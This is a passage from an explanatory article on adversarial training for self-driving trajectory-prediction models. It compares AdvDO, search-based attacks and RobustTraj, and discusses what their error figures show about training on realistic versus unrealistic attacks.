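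The AdvDO study trained one copy of AgentFormer on AdvDO attacks, which use only paths a real car could drive, and another on the older search attack, which includes some paths no real car could drive. The table shows the average prediction error in metres under each attack. The miss rate is the share of forecasts on normal data that were too far from the car's actual path.

| Training | Error under search attack | Error under AdvDO | Miss rate, no attack |
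|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 2.34 | 3.39 | 28.2% |
| Search attack | 2.72 | 2.81 | 37.8% |
| AdvDO | 2.42 | 2.54 | 35.1% |

Training on AdvDO's attacks worked better in every column. Cao and colleagues say this may be because the search attack's paths are unrealistic. But AdvDO is also a much stronger attack, and training against a stronger attack would probably help more even if both were equally realistic. Training on a version of the search attack that obeyed the car's limits would have helped separate the two explanations.

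The paper reports a 54% improvement in robustness, meaning that the training removed 54% of the error AdvDO had added. The training also increased misses in normal driving. Both trained models did worse than the original against the search attack, including the one trained on that attack.

Later work by an overlapping group got better results by training on less realistic attacks. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) let the attacker move each recorded position by up to 0.5 or 1 metre, with no limits on acceleration or steering. Their method, RobustTraj, removes the random step in the model's forecasts while searching for attacks, which makes the search more effective. It also trains on normal data alongside the attacks, which keeps the model accurate.

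Under attacks with shifts of up to 1 metre, RobustTraj cut AgentFormer's error from 8.57 to 2.86 metres, while raising its error on normal data from 1.86 to 1.95 metres. When the researchers connected the model to a planner, collisions under attack fell from 10 to none. Ordinary adversarial training gave errors of 6.81 metres under attack and 2.56 metres on normal data.

RobustTraj used the bicycle model to generate extra, realistic training paths. On a smaller version of AgentFormer, these paths reduced the error on normal data from 2.23 to 2.14 metres, but reduced the error under attacks with shifts of up to 0.5 metres only from 3.71 to 3.69 metres.

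Another option is to smooth each observed path before forecasting. Zhang and colleagues combined smoothing with training on altered paths and reduced error under attack by 28%. Cao, Xu and colleagues argue that such defences work less well against adaptive attacks. An attacker can choose a path that is already smooth, and a real car produces fairly smooth paths anyway.

These results don't support the claim that training on realistic attacks is enough, or that unrealistic attacks are always a good substitute. In *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) compared training on realistic and unrealistic examples for text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Unrealistic examples worked as well as realistic ones in some cases and helped only a little in others.

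### Defending against digital attacks too

Engineers who train a model only against realistic attacks have to know in advance which attacks are realistic, and that is hard to judge. The cardboard boards beside the parked Tesla were physically possible, but they made the car's reported heading reverse between frames. A prediction model trained only on drivable paths would never have encountered such an input. The relevant limits for training are therefore the limits on the data the model receives, because an attack on an earlier stage can produce data that no moving car could.

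A larger set of changes also covers some physical attacks that nobody has invented yet. If engineers could prove a limit on the harm from every change in the set, that limit would hold for every physical attack within it. RobustTraj doesn't prove such a limit, since its results come from one search method, but training against the larger set is a step towards one.

Compromised software is another reason to consider digital attacks. Man and colleagues exclude these attacks because an attacker with access to the sensor data might also be able to rewrite the detector's output or the driving decisions directly, which intrusion detection should prevent. The objection is fair if the attacker controls the whole computer. But an attacker who has compromised only one camera or its data link can't rewrite the decisions, so a robust model could still limit the damage.

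Training against a wider set of attacks can reduce accuracy in normal driving, as ordinary adversarial training did with AgentFormer. The training also helps only if the set includes the attacks that matter. For example, a set that limits changes to 8 brightness levels per pixel excludes printed patches.
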